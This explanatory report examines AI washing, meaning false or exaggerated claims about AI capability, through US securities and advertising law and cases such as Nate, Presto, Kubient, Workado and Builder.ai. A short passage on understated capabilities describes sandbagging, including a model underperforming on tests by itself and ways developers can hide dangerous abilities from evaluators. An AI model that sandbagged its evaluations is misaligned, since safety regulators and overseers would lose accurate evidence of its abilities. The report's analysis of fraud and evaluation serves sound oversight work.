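# How Fraudulent AI Capability Claims Distort Forecasting and Safety Priorities

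## What counts as a false AI capability claim

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do a particular task at a particular level of accuracy or autonomy. Investors, forecasters and governments rely on such claims because they can rarely test the systems themselves. Some claims are false, and US regulators and prosecutors have charged several firms and founders over them. Making false or exaggerated statements about a firm's use of AI, or about what its AI can do, is usually called AI washing, by analogy with greenwashing.

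In April 2025 Matthew Podolsky, then acting US attorney for the Southern District of New York, announced an indictment against the founder of Nate, a shopping app whose advertised AI was, prosecutors allege, mostly people in a call centre. In his office's press release, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, he said that such deception hurts the investors it fools, draws money away from honest start-ups, leaves investors "skeptical of real breakthroughs" and in the end slows the development of AI.

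Those are three causal claims, and each can be tested with evidence. Diverted capital should show up in funding data, and scepticism in investors' valuations of honest firms. A slowdown in AI itself is much harder to detect, since nobody can observe the research that the lost money would have paid for. Podolsky gave no figures, and an indictment doesn't need to include any. This section explains what makes a capability claim false, and later sections test the three claims.

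### Five grades of misstatement

Suppose a firm that sells invoice-reading software announces that the software handles 95% of invoices without human help, when the true figure is far lower. How bad the announcement is depends on what people at the firm knew and what they left out.

A founder might announce that the firm's software processes 95% of invoices correctly. This is deliberate fraud if the founder knows that clerks type in nearly every invoice. It is reckless exaggeration if nobody has measured the software's accuracy and an engineer has warned that it fails on most invoices. It is selective reporting if the firm tried twelve versions, got 60 to 75% on eleven of them and published only the twelfth score. It is honest error if the engineers ran what they thought was a fair test and didn't notice that most of the test invoices were also in the training data. *International AI Safety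 Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research on advanced AI, calls this fault data contamination. Puffery would be an announcement without a figure, such as calling the product "the smartest bookkeeper on the planet".

American securities law normally treats only deliberate deception and reckless exaggeration as fraud. Its central provision, Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), forbids untrue or misleading statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important (Nisli 2026). A 95% success rate for a firm's only product is clearly material. The rule also requires scienter, a guilty state of mind, which is harder to establish. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court defined scienter as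 intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, and held that investors cannot sue for damages under the rule without alleging it. Negligence is not enough, so the engineers with the contaminated test did not commit fraud under the rule, even if they were somewhat careless.

Hamilton (2007), in *Supreme Court Talks About Recklessness Being Tantamount to Scienter*, noted that the Supreme Court had never decided whether recklessness counts as scienter, but that every federal appeals court to consider the question had held that it does. The Ninth Circuit's jury instruction, *18.5 Securities—Knowingly and Recklessly*, requires "an extreme departure from ordinary care" and a danger of misleading investors that the defendant either knew about or must have seen. The founder who ignored the engineer's warning probably meets that standard, but a founder who never asked might not.

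Puffery doesn't count as a false claim because nobody can prove it false. Bloomberg Government's *Overpromising Gen AI's Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies* (2025) describes a suit against Upstart, whose AI model competes with models based on FICO credit scores. A federal court in Ohio treated the phrase "fairly magical thing" as loose optimism, but held that investors could sue over the claim that the model had a "significant advantage" over its FICO-based rivals. Neither phrase contains a number; the court asked whether anyone could check the statement. Nisli concedes that the boundary is unclear when a firm has exaggerated a real product rather than invented one.

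The key decision on selective reporting is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), a dispute about fuel-oil storage. The court held that Rule 10b-5(b) covers half-truths, which are true as far as they go but leave out critical qualifications, and not pure omissions, where a firm stays silent. The invoice firm may therefore keep all twelve scores to itself, but if it advertises only the best one, it risks telling a half-truth. Doing so intentionally or recklessly would make the selective reporting fraud.

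These grades are of little help to a forecaster. Four of the five put the same wrong 95% into a forecast of, say, how soon software will replace accounts clerks, and the mistake is the same size whatever the founder believed. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) leaves intent out of its definition of AI hype, which covers any claim about performance or capability that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Thais traces such claims to faulty testing and badly built datasets as well as to deception. Honest errors may last longest, since the people who make them defend them in good faith, and a contaminated public test can inflate many firms' scores at once. Puffery probably distorts forecasts least, because it provides nothing to put into a calculation, though enough of it from hundreds of firms could still change a reader's sense of how fast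 the field is moving.

Court records undercount false claims. They miss most puffery, selective reporting and honest error. They also miss some fraud, because a private plaintiff must state facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter before a case can go ahead. According to the American Bar Association's *AI Washing* (2026), the lead plaintiff in a suit against Tempus AI, a precision-medicine company, withdrew in 2025, lacking enough information to meet that standard. The withdrawal does not show whether the company's claims were true.

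### Capability, use, revenue and promise

Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks or functions that a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) recommends that evaluators specify, among other things, the system's name and version, its settings, the extra tools it could use and its limits on text or queries. Such details are easy to leave out, and omitting them can turn a true result into a false claim, as when "95% of typed invoices from one supplier" becomes "95% of invoices".

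Even a well-described test records how a system performed on one occasion, whereas a capability claim is about an underlying ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies cognitive science's distinction between competence and performance. A child who understands that other people can hold false beliefs may still fail a test of that understanding because the wording confused her. A language model may fail the same test because it cannot answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show that it has the ability. A single pass or failure therefore doesn't settle whether a system has an ability, so some capability claims will remain open to honest dispute even after testing.

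A firm can misstate three other things that are easily confused with capability. The first is whether it uses AI at all, and for what. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) gives the example of a company that relabels an ordinary rules-based workflow "AI-powered". Some of the first AI-washing cases were of this kind, but Fortune (2026) reports that many newer disputes are no longer about whether the AI exists. Presto Automation, for instance, had a working speech-recognition product for drive-through restaurants. The SEC found that the company had falsely claimed the product eliminated the need for human order-takers, when the vast majority of orders needed substantial human intervention. A count of "fake AI" firms would miss this misstatement of capability.

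Claims about revenue are also distinct from claims about capability. Prosecutors allege that the founder of Joonko, a company with an AI product for recruiting diverse staff, lied to investors about how many customers it had and how much it earned. Even if proved, that lie would not show how well the software worked. Good software also does not guarantee sales. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) treats capability as making productivity possible without ensuring it. Investors who sued the software company GitLab complained that demand for its AI features was weak and that it could not make money from them. The court dismissed the case. Sales do not prove ability either, because a service that people secretly run by hand can have real customers and income.

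The last kind of claim is a promise about the future. In 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, described self-driving as almost a solved problem, one of several such predictions that Thais collects. Anyone could check that prediction by waiting a few years. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) coins the term "deep hype" for promises that reach so far into an undefined future that almost nobody can verify them now. Its main case is artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any intellectual task a human can. Such promises may still come true.

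Of the four, only capability belongs directly in a forecast of what AI will be able to do. The others enter the forecast when someone treats them as evidence of capability, for example when an analyst takes a firm's rising sales as proof that its software works.

### From claim to decision

A false claim causes distortion only when somebody responds to it. A firm makes the claim, and others repeat it. Readers believe it, or they doubt it and start to doubt similar claims. An analyst or official then bases a valuation, forecast or risk assessment on the resulting belief, and someone acts on that. In the invented case, a trade magazine reports the 95% but drops the words "typed invoices", a consultant cites the article in a projection of clerical jobs, and a ministry closes a training course for bookkeepers.

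The sequence can stop at any point. An editor may check with the engineers, or the ministry may ignore the projection. Proof that a founder lied establishes only the first step, and Podolsky's three harms all occur later. Scepticism arises when readers decide what to believe. Capital is diverted by decisions at the end of the sequence, and slower AI development would be the combined effect of many such decisions.

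False claims spread mostly because they are hard to check. Developers know what data they trained on and how their models did on internal tests, while outsiders often do not; Bengio and colleagues treat this gap as a basic obstacle for policymakers. Carro and colleagues warn that without well-designed evaluations, governments may rely on "incomplete, misleading, or selectively reported information". *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) describes firms that use cautious wording in their annual reports but make bolder versions of the same claims in promotional videos and investor presentations, so someone who reads only the filings finds little to object to. Thais argues that research, funding and media coverage reinforce one another, and money raised on one exaggerated claim can pay for the next.

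### Two opposite errors

More fraud makes readers more likely both to believe false claims and to disbelieve true ones. Suppose investors hear a hundred claims like the invoice firm's and cannot tell which are true. The false-claim rate is the probability that a firm announces a capability it does not have. As this rate rises, investors who trust as readily as before will believe more false claims. Those who notice the fraud will trust every claim less, including the true ones, and so turn away more honest firms. This loss of trust is the credibility discount.

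*Detecting Corporate AI-Washing* compares the result of AI-washing to George Akerlof's "market for lemons" (1970), an economic model in which buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones. It argues that investment drifts towards the firms with the most convincing story. This argument depends on true and false claims being hard to tell apart. If buyers can test claims cheaply and reliably, they can reject the false ones and still trust the true ones.

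Disbelief in AI capabilities has received far less attention than hype. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) documented it among researchers who work on language software. A 2017 paper had shown that small additions to a text could fool reading-comprehension systems. Later papers kept citing this as a weakness of current systems, although by 2019 newer models had halved the error rate on those tests. Bowman also sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed language models, and none examined a model released after the summer of 2019. Those models are long obsolete, but the reasoning about harm still applies. People who see a system work every day will stop listening to experts who say it cannot, and will also ignore their warnings that it is biased. People who underrate present systems cannot prepare for the next ones. Bowman saw this pessimism as partly a reaction to earlier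 hype, which fits the idea of a credibility discount. However, the paper interprets how scholars cite each other and does not measure how fraud affects investors.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting too early can entrench ineffective rules and waiting for proof can leave society exposed to serious harm. An official who believes a false claim about a dangerous system is likely to act too early, and one who dismisses a true claim is likely to wait too long.

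Developers can also gain by understating a dangerous capability. A developer that would exaggerate its model's skill in biology to a drug company has reason to understate the same skill to a safety regulator, who might delay the release. The usual word for deliberate underperformance on a test is sandbagging. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that people often think of sandbagging as something developers do to get a better result from an outside evaluator, though a model can also do it by itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists some of the ways a developer can do it: making little effort to draw out the dangerous ability, giving outside testers a weaker version, skipping the relevant test, or leaving key results out of the report.

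No one knows how often developers do any of this. The online essay *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published test results that often seemed strong, but had mostly failed to explain why those results showed their models to be safe. This criticism does not show that the companies concealed anything. A later essay, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, reported that the same three companies and xAI had begun to say that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, which obliged them to show that their safeguards worked.

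## How false capability claims are made and exposed

Exaggerated claims are easier to study than understated ones, because US regulators have described in detail how companies made them. The methods are older than the AI boom. *The First Real Test* (2026), a briefing by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that represents companies in securities investigations, compares the AI cases with those of the blood-testing company Theranos and the electric lorry maker Nikola. According to the SEC, Theranos processed most samples on modified commercial machines while promoting its own analyser, and Nikola's founder used a video of a prototype that seemed to be driving along a road but was rolling down a slope.

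Software makes it easier to pass off human work as a program's, because the customer sees only a finished order or text on a screen. A clerk overseas can often produce that as well as a program can.

### Hidden workers: Nate

Nate promised an app that would handle the checkout stage of online shopping. A shopper would tap "buy" on a pair of trainers, and the software would choose the size, enter the address and card details, and confirm the order on any retailer's site. Albert Saniger, who founded the company in 2018, raised more than $42 million for it, according to the SEC. In April 2025 the SEC sued him and federal prosecutors announced his indictment. He has pleaded not guilty, and the authorities' claims about his conduct remain allegations.

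In February 2020 an employee of a venture capital fund asked Saniger how often a human had to intervene. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), he replied that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, excluding problems such as declined cards and sold-out goods, and assuming that Nate's users were typical of the whole world. For the shoppers and sites that Nate was targeting, he put the figure above 99%. These qualifications probably made the claim more convincing, since they sound like the result of careful testing. The SEC alleges that people, including overseas contract workers, were completing virtually every order by hand. Within five weeks of the exchange, that fund and another had each invested $4 million.

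Nate raised about $34 million more in a round that closed in June 2021. The SEC alleges that an employee who worked on automation confirmed to Saniger in a Slack message that month that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Saniger also sold $3 million of his own shares that month.

Nate did try to build the AI. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says that Saniger acquired AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but that it could never complete purchases consistently. In autumn 2021 he had engineers build bots, simpler programs that work only on the websites they have been trained on. In its pitch to early investors, Nate had dismissed bots because they crashed whenever a shop added a product. Once it had the bots, Nate could truthfully have advertised partial automation, though not the kind it had described to investors.

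Keeping the secret meant withholding information from employees as well as investors. Prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted access to an internal dashboard showing the automation rate and justified this by calling the data a trade secret. The SEC adds that he told the automation engineers not to discuss the AI's progress with other employees, so most of Nate's staff did not know how little of the AI worked.

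Investors could use the app themselves, but this was a poor test because their orders allegedly received special treatment. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through, and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could promptly complete any orders those people placed later. After a tropical storm hit the Philippines in October 2021, Nate opened a second call centre in Romania to deal with the backlog, and Saniger had staff put investors' orders first, according to CBS News' *Former nate CEO who used human workers instead of AI*, a report on the indictment.

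Malique Morris exposed Nate in June 2022 in The Information's *'AI' Shopping Startup Exaggerated Tech Capabilities to Potential Investors*, citing two people with direct knowledge of the company's practices. They said workers in the Philippines had entered customers' details by hand for "a significant portion" of transactions in 2021, sometimes hours after the customer tapped the button. This is a milder accusation than the prosecutors' claim of "effectively zero percent" automation. The bots handled some orders late that year, which may explain part of the difference.

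Saniger allegedly kept denying it after the article appeared. Quinn Emanuel reports that he said people handled payment risk, data labelling, training and a few "edge cases" among purchases. Nate failed to complete its next funding round and closed in January 2023. In June 2026 both cases against Saniger were still at an early stage, and the criminal court had set a status conference for 5 November. Quinn Emanuel considers this the first AI-disclosure case to head for trial instead of a settlement.

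### Borrowed technology and a misleading rate: Presto

Unlike Nate's app, Presto Automation's drive-through voice system ran on working AI. The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2025) found that the company misstated who had made the technology and how much it could do without human help. Presto accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

From November 2021 to September 2022, every unit Presto had in commercial use ran on speech technology owned and operated by a supplier, Hi Auto. Presto's filings nevertheless referred to "our technology", although the company did not start developing its own voice AI until early 2022. One press release mentioned a partnership with Hi Auto, but the SEC judged that this did not adequately inform investors of how much Presto depended on the supplier.

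This concealment misled people about Presto more than about AI, since another company might well have had a system with those abilities. It could still distort a forecast, because an analyst counting the firms that had independently solved drive-through ordering would have counted Hi Auto's system twice.

Presto's own version, which reached restaurants in September 2022, needed a person to complete every order. Speech recognition turned the customer's words into text and displayed it to an agent in a country such as the Philippines or India. The agent entered the order, and the system turned the confirmation into speech, so the customer heard a machine rather than the agent. Presto nevertheless claimed in five registration statements filed between October 2022 and May 2023 that it had eliminated human order-taking.

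In presentations to investors, Presto reported "automated order completion" rates of 95% to 99% at its largest customer's restaurants, and later "non-intervention" rates above 95%. It counted an order as a success whenever no restaurant employee had to take over, so an agent in Manila could type in the whole order without lowering the rate. Most people would take these rates to mean that a machine had handled the orders alone. Presto (2023) eventually explained its definition in a filing.

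The rate depended heavily on the definition of intervention. If any human help counts, the original version completed no orders without intervention, because people entered every one. A more advanced version, which Presto began piloting in June 2023, needed a person to enter about 70% of orders, so it handled at most about 30% alone. Presto's claimed rates were too high even by its own definition. In December 2023 it disclosed an average of 85% across the restaurants using its technology, with 95% or more at only some of them.

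Some Presto executives had warned that the company's claims were misleading. In October 2022, one warned colleagues not to use the term "automation rate" with customers because it wrongly implied that nobody was supervising. In January 2023, another objected that Presto was advertising accuracy above 95% to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". The SEC found that several other senior executives had raised similar concerns.

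Presto corrected its claims in stages, and only after learning that the SEC was investigating. In October 2023 it disclosed that off-site agents entered and corrected orders. In November it said that more than 70% of orders needed agents. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Powered Drive-Thru Is Actually Run Almost Fully by Humans* (2023) brought these filings to a wider audience on 7 December. A week later Presto explained that the 70% applied only to the few restaurants piloting the newer version, and that agents handled every order at most of the others, which made the headline more accurate than the company's November figure.

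Months earlier, a short seller, an investor who profits when a share price falls, had questioned who was buying Presto's system, but not who was taking the orders. According to Pomerantz LLP (2023), a law firm seeking clients for a possible lawsuit, White Diamond published a one-page brief in April 2023 about a McDonald's logo that had appeared among the customers on Presto's website.

Presto's technology may since have caught up with some of its claims. In Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*, interim chief executive Gee Lefevre described a later version that works without remote agents and asks restaurant staff for help when it gets stuck. He said its efficiency was "significantly higher" than before but declined to give exact numbers, which outsiders had good reason to want given how Presto had used numbers in the past. Presto (2025)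 then announced a sale of its assets to investors who would run the business as a private company. Private companies normally don't have to make the kind of filings that had revealed the most about the old Presto.

### Invented results: Kubient

Kubient, an advertising-technology company, sold software called KAI that was supposed to detect fake views of online adverts, which fraudsters generate with programs to drive up what advertisers pay. In its 2020 initial public offering documents, Kubient said that KAI had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data in real time and had prevented about 300% more fraud than competing products. Whereas people did the advertised work at Nate and Presto, the SEC alleged that Kubient had analysed no actual data, according to Quinn Emanuel's summary of the complaint.

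To support its claim of "300% more", which means four times as much, Kubient would have had to run the same advertising traffic through KAI and its competitors' products. It would also have needed an independent way to identify fake views, because a program that flags four times as many views may simply be raising more false alarms. Even without understanding the software, a prospective investor could have asked which products Kubient had compared, on whose traffic, and how it had identified the fake views.

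Kubient was preparing to sell shares to the public, which brings in auditors and lawyers. Auditors might still miss an invention like this, because they examine a company's accounts and do not normally test how accurate its software is. The SEC also charged the chief executive, Paul Roberts, with fraud and with lying to the auditors. Roberts pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case, and in March 2025 a court sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. Of the five companies discussed here, Kubient is the only one whose chief executive has been convicted over the claims.

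### Untested accuracy: Workado

Workado sold a tool that judged whether a person or an AI had written a piece of text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law against deceptive advertising, alleged that independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose text. If half the texts in a test come from AI, a coin toss would be right about 50% of the time. Workado settled the case.

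The FTC's explanation was that the detector's training data did not match its advertised use. Workado had told customers that it developed the detector on a wide range of writing, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing. A detector like that might do well on research papers and still be nearly useless to a marketing firm checking its freelancers' blog posts. The invented bookkeeping firm's 95% figure had a similar fault, since it applied only to typed invoices from one supplier. This fault can arise without a hidden call centre or forged report if nobody tests the product on the material customers will give it.

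Customers could have discovered the problem in an afternoon by running the detector on ten blog posts written by colleagues and ten produced by a chatbot. A tool that is right 98% of the time will get fewer than sixteen of the twenty correct only about once in 26,000 such tests, while a tool that is right 53% of the time will get sixteen or more correct only about once in eighty. A test this small could not distinguish 98% accuracy from 94%, but the gap here was so large that customers hardly needed a more careful study. The texts need to be the kind the customer cares about, since Workado's detector might have passed a test made up of academic abstracts.

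### Builder.ai and the 700 engineers

Builder.ai, a London start-up backed by Microsoft, built apps for businesses with the help of an AI assistant called Natasha. When it collapsed in 2025, news sites and social media reported, apparently wrongly, that Natasha had really been 700 engineers in India pretending to be an AI. The story fitted what people had learned from cases such as Nate.

*Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"*, an article in The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, is based on interviews with several former employees. They described a real code generator that about fifteen engineers worked on and that Builder.ai announced in December 2023. It broke a customer's specification into tasks and asked a language model to plan each one. It then wrote tests, generated the code, and submitted the code for review only if it passed every test. The generator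 used OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, and the team ran its own coding tests on each new model to decide which to use.

These witnesses have a personal stake, since they fear that the story will damage their careers. They also thought their system was about as capable as Devin and Factory, two well-known AI coding products, which is itself a capability claim from the people who built it. But their evidence that the generator existed is much better than the evidence that it didn't. They gave technical details, and the company had shown the generator working in videos from April 2024. The Financial Times traced the rumour to an X post by a self-described crypto enthusiast with no record of reporting. A finance writer with more than 500,000 LinkedIn followers passed it on, and publications then quoted the post. The Pragmatic Engineer had also repeated the claim, and corrected it a week later.

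The story was also technically implausible. A coding task that users expect an AI to finish quickly takes a person perhaps ten to thirty minutes, so customers would soon have become suspicious. To keep up, the hidden engineers would have had to use AI themselves, and by 2024 connecting a language model directly was far cheaper than hiring 700 people to imitate one.

Builder.ai did depend on many human programmers. Outsourcing companies in India, Vietnam, Romania and elsewhere supplied between 500 and 1,000 of them to work on customers' apps, which is probably where the number 700 came from. In 2021 the company openly advertised that Natasha and a "network of geeks" would build the customer's idea. The denial also doesn't settle whether the company's earlier claims were true. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that the firm, then called Engineer.ai, relied on human engineers for most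 of the work it credited to AI.

A forecaster would want to know what share of a typical app the code generator wrote without a programmer's help, and neither the rumour nor the denial includes that figure. Someone who believed the rumour would have concluded that a well-funded company could not generate code with AI in 2024, even though its engineers were doing so with models that anyone could rent.

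The serious allegations against Builder.ai concerned its finances. According to the Financial Times, as quoted by The Pragmatic Engineer, the company cut its estimate of 2024 revenue from $220 million to about $55 million and its 2023 sales from $180 million to roughly $45 million, so both original figures were about four times too high. Lenders seized its remaining cash, and new investors stayed away. Bloomberg Law's *Builder.ai Ex-CFO Subpoenaed in US for Auditor Communications* (2025) reported that FBI officers served the former finance chief, Andres Elizondo, with a subpoena in August 2025. Prosecutors wanted information about possible wire fraud, securities fraud and conspiracy, but a subpoena is not an accusation against the person who receives it.

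### Who found out, and how long it took

| Company | How the truth came out | A cheap check for an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Nate | A reporter, from people with direct knowledge | Place many orders at once from accounts unknown to the company |
| Presto | Its own filings, after the SEC began investigating | Ask what counts as an "intervention" and who enters the orders |
| Kubient | Charges by the SEC and prosecutors | Ask for the data behind the comparison |
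| Workado | An FTC complaint citing independent tests | Run twenty texts of known origin through the detector |
| Builder.ai (revenue) | Revised accounts, reported by the press | None: outsiders could not see the accounts |

Nate's secret lasted more than two years after the email about success rates, and almost three more years passed before anyone was charged. Presto disclosed its human agents about a year after it first claimed that its own technology had eliminated human order-taking. The charges over Kubient came four years after its share offering. These cases are too few to establish a typical delay, and they probably understate it because they exclude frauds that nobody has discovered yet.

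Insiders at both Nate and Presto knew of the problems first. Nate's engineers regularly told Saniger that the AI did not work, according to the SEC, and Presto's executives argued over terminology for months. The information became public in different ways. Nisli notes that the SEC does not routinely review private start-ups' fundraising documents, so a fraud can go unnoticed until an investor or an employee comes forward. At Nate, people with inside knowledge talked to a reporter. Presto was listed on the stock exchange, so its claims appeared in public filings, where the SEC could check them against the facts and Presto had to publish its corrections.

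Presto's stock market listing did little to help investors before the SEC stepped in. The SEC found that one analyst who covered the shares had not known how many orders human workers were taking until reading the November 2023 filing. The analyst had understood "non-intervention" to mean no human help. But some professionals learned a good deal by asking. In December 2022, an asset manager who had met Presto's executives told the company it should disclose that it had only one commercial deployment of the voice product and no patented technology.

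Backing from well-known investors turned out to be weak evidence that a product worked. Nate had money from Coatue Management and Forerunner Ventures, two prominent venture capital firms. Engineers at Builder.ai told The Pragmatic Engineer that they had seen no warning signs, and Microsoft's investment had seemed to show strong confidence in the company. Each new investor may have relied on the previous one's vetting.

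Short sellers contributed little to these five cases, though one did more to expose iLearningEngines, a business-automation company. Short sellers need publicly traded shares to bet against, and Nate and Builder.ai were private. Reporters can investigate private companies, but they depend on sources, and when Builder.ai collapsed, the press quickly repeated a claim that had none.

### Which claims were cheap to test

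Workado's claim was the easiest to check because the product was on public sale and the right answers were known in advance. It is harder to find out whether a person is doing the work. Nate's investors received the orders they placed, which was evidence that Nate could complete a purchase but not that software had made it.

Investors could have learned more by timing orders. Saniger allegedly told one fund that the average order took ten seconds to process, while some customers waited hours. An investor could have borrowed phones from friends whose addresses were not on any list, placed fifty orders at once with unfamiliar retailers, and noted when each confirmation arrived. Working software would have processed most of the orders about as quickly as a single one, while a call centre would have built up a queue unless many of its workers were idle. The check is imperfect because software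 can also slow down under load and some retailers confirm late. But for the price of fifty orders, it would have given investors good reason to demand the dashboard before putting in $4 million.

The same approach would have worked less well on Presto, because a drive-through serves one car at a time, Presto's agents were already waiting, and customers heard a synthetic voice whether or not a person had typed the order. The easy check was to ask whether "non-intervention" also meant no intervention by workers outside the restaurant. The answer would have been either the truth or a specific lie, and a specific lie would have been much easier to challenge later than an ambiguous percentage.

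## What regulators have charged, proved and penalised

Investors and customers who cannot check a claim in advance depend on the authorities to punish false claims afterwards. In the United States, the SEC acts for investors and the FTC for customers, while federal prosecutors can seek prison sentences for deceiving either. Each has to prove different things, so the same false statement may be a crime, a civil violation or neither, depending on who heard it and what evidence remains of what the speaker knew or intended.

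### What each authority must show

| Who brings the case | What they must show | State of mind | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC, under Rule 10b-5 | A materially misleading statement connected with buying or selling securities | Scienter | More likely than not |
| SEC, under Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act | A materially misleading statement that brought in money from a sale of securities | Negligence is enough | More likely than not |
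| Federal prosecutors | A scheme to defraud that used material falsehoods | Intent to deceive | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| FTC | A material claim likely to mislead reasonable customers, or a factual claim without adequate evidence | None | More likely than not |
| Investors suing under Rule 10b-5 | What the SEC must show, plus reliance on the statement and a loss that it caused | Scienter | More likely than not |

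Suppose the invoice-reading firm advertised 95% accuracy to bookkeepers and repeated the figure to investors without having measured it. The FTC would have the easiest case, because since the 1970s it has taken a factual claim in an advertisement to imply that the seller has evidence for it. Advertising the figure without measuring it would therefore be a violation, whatever the true accuracy.

The SEC would have to show that the figure was misleading and that it mattered to investors. If the firm was selling shares, carelessness would be enough under Section 17(a)(2), though not under Rule 10b-5. The SEC would not have to prove that anyone relied on the figure or lost money.

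Prosecutors would have to convince a jury that the founder meant to deceive, which is hard if the founder never asked for the accuracy data. An insider's testimony can help prove intent. Law360's *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud* reports that a California jury convicted Japheth Dillman of fraud for falsely telling investors that his company's automated trading platform was already running. His co-founder testified against him under a plea agreement. The company dealt in cryptocurrency rather than AI, but the lie was much like the one alleged at Nate.

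None of these rules cover puffery, and predictions are partly protected. Since 1995, a listed company has generally been safe from private suits over a forecast if it attached meaningful warnings or if investors cannot prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. This safe harbour does not bind the SEC or cover initial public offerings. It also does not cover statements about what a product does today, so a cautious lawyer would tell the invoice firm to say that its software "is expected to reach" 95%. That wording is safer for the firm but gives forecasters a number that nobody can check yet.

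Precise wording also protects companies, and it makes their claims more useful to others. Investors in Stem, an energy technology company, sued over claims about how much its Athena software did automatically. According to Brassil (2025), the judge dismissed the case, saying that the company's statements had "clearly pointed out certain functions of Athena that were automated".

### The SEC's cases

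The SEC settled its first AI-washing cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers. Toronto-based Delphia had said from 2019 to 2023 that it fed clients' data into AI that could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". The SEC (2024) found that the firm had no such system, which was a matter of fact even if the boast about prediction might pass as puffery. Global Predictions, in San Francisco, had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and misrepresented its platform as offering expert AI-driven forecasts. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, and neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

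Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over "AI-Washing"* (2024) lists the charges, which came under Sections 206(2) and 206(4) of the Investment Advisers Act. Neither section requires scienter, so the orders do not establish that anyone at either firm lied on purpose, although people often cite them as the first AI frauds. Global Predictions' $175,000 penalty covered more than false AI claims, since the firm had also advertised a tax service it did not offer and put an improper liability clause in its contracts.

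The SEC and prosecutors can describe the same company differently. In June 2024 both charged Ilit Raz, the founder of the recruitment start-up Joonko. Rhinesmith, Marcus and colleagues compared the two documents in *AI Washing Enforcement Continues, Highlighting Risks to Companies and Investors*. The SEC's complaint covered Raz's statements about the technology, including a claim to use "seven different AI algorithms", and alleged that investors had considered the technology important, which bears on whether the statements were material. The indictment concentrated on revenue, customers, a forged bank statement and fictitious purchase orders, and mentioned no specific false statement about AI.

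Prosecutors probably had a practical reason for this. A forged bank statement is strong evidence of intent, whereas experts might argue for days in front of a jury about what counts as an algorithm. If prosecutors often make this choice, criminal cases will leave out many false capability claims, even when prosecutors charge the people who made them.

The SEC's case against GenesisAI, a Miami start-up that promoted an online marketplace for AI products, shows that the agency can bring charges based on negligence. *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) alleges that the company and its founder raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 investors between December 2019 and December 2024. They projected revenue of up to $250 million by 2024 and claimed to have as many as 25 partnerships and a waiting list of customers. According to the SEC, the marketplace remained in testing until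 2022 and was never commercially viable, the partnerships were unenforceable, and the waiting list did not exist.

The revenue figures were predictions, but the SEC could bring charges over them because it alleged that they had no reasonable basis and that the defendants should have known this. Both defendants settled in August 2026 without admitting the allegations. Cheishvili agreed to repay $50,000 plus about $9,000 in interest and to pay a $50,000 penalty, together about 2% of what the company had raised. The SEC's allegations concern sales prospects, so they provide little evidence about how well any AI model on the marketplace worked.

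### The FTC's cases

The FTC applied the substantiation test most clearly in its case against DoNotPay, announced in September 2024 as part of Operation AI Comply. DoNotPay had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and promised to replace a $200 billion legal industry. The FTC alleged that the company had hired no lawyers and had never tested whether its chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's, so the agency didn't have to measure how bad the chatbot was. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, warn past subscribers about the product's limits, and stop claiming without evidence that it could replace professionals.

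Most of the other cases in the group were not mainly about false claims of AI capability. Three concerned schemes that sold online shops with promises of easy income. The FTC put customers' losses at $25 million or more for Ascend Ecom and more than $15.9 million for FBA Machine. Both advertised AI tools, but customers were mainly buying the promised income. The FTC charged the writing assistant Rytr over a working feature that could produce unlimited detailed customer reviews, which the agency said would almost certainly be false. Two of the five commissioners voted against that case, and the FTC set the resulting order aside in December 2025. Anyone counting AI enforcement actions to measure false capability claims would have to leave out Rytr and probably the shop schemes.

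The Air AI case only partly concerns capability claims. The company advertised "conversational AI" that could replace human customer service staff, but it also sold coaching and licences to resell its services. In August 2025 the FTC alleged that it had misrepresented its services' performance, made false or unsupported claims about earnings, and rarely honoured its refund guarantee. Some customers lost as much as $250,000. The agency's consumer protection director, Christopher Mufarrige, said that companies like this also "undermine legitimate business's adoption of AI". This is a causal claim, like Podolsky's remarks about Nate, and the announcement included no evidence for it.

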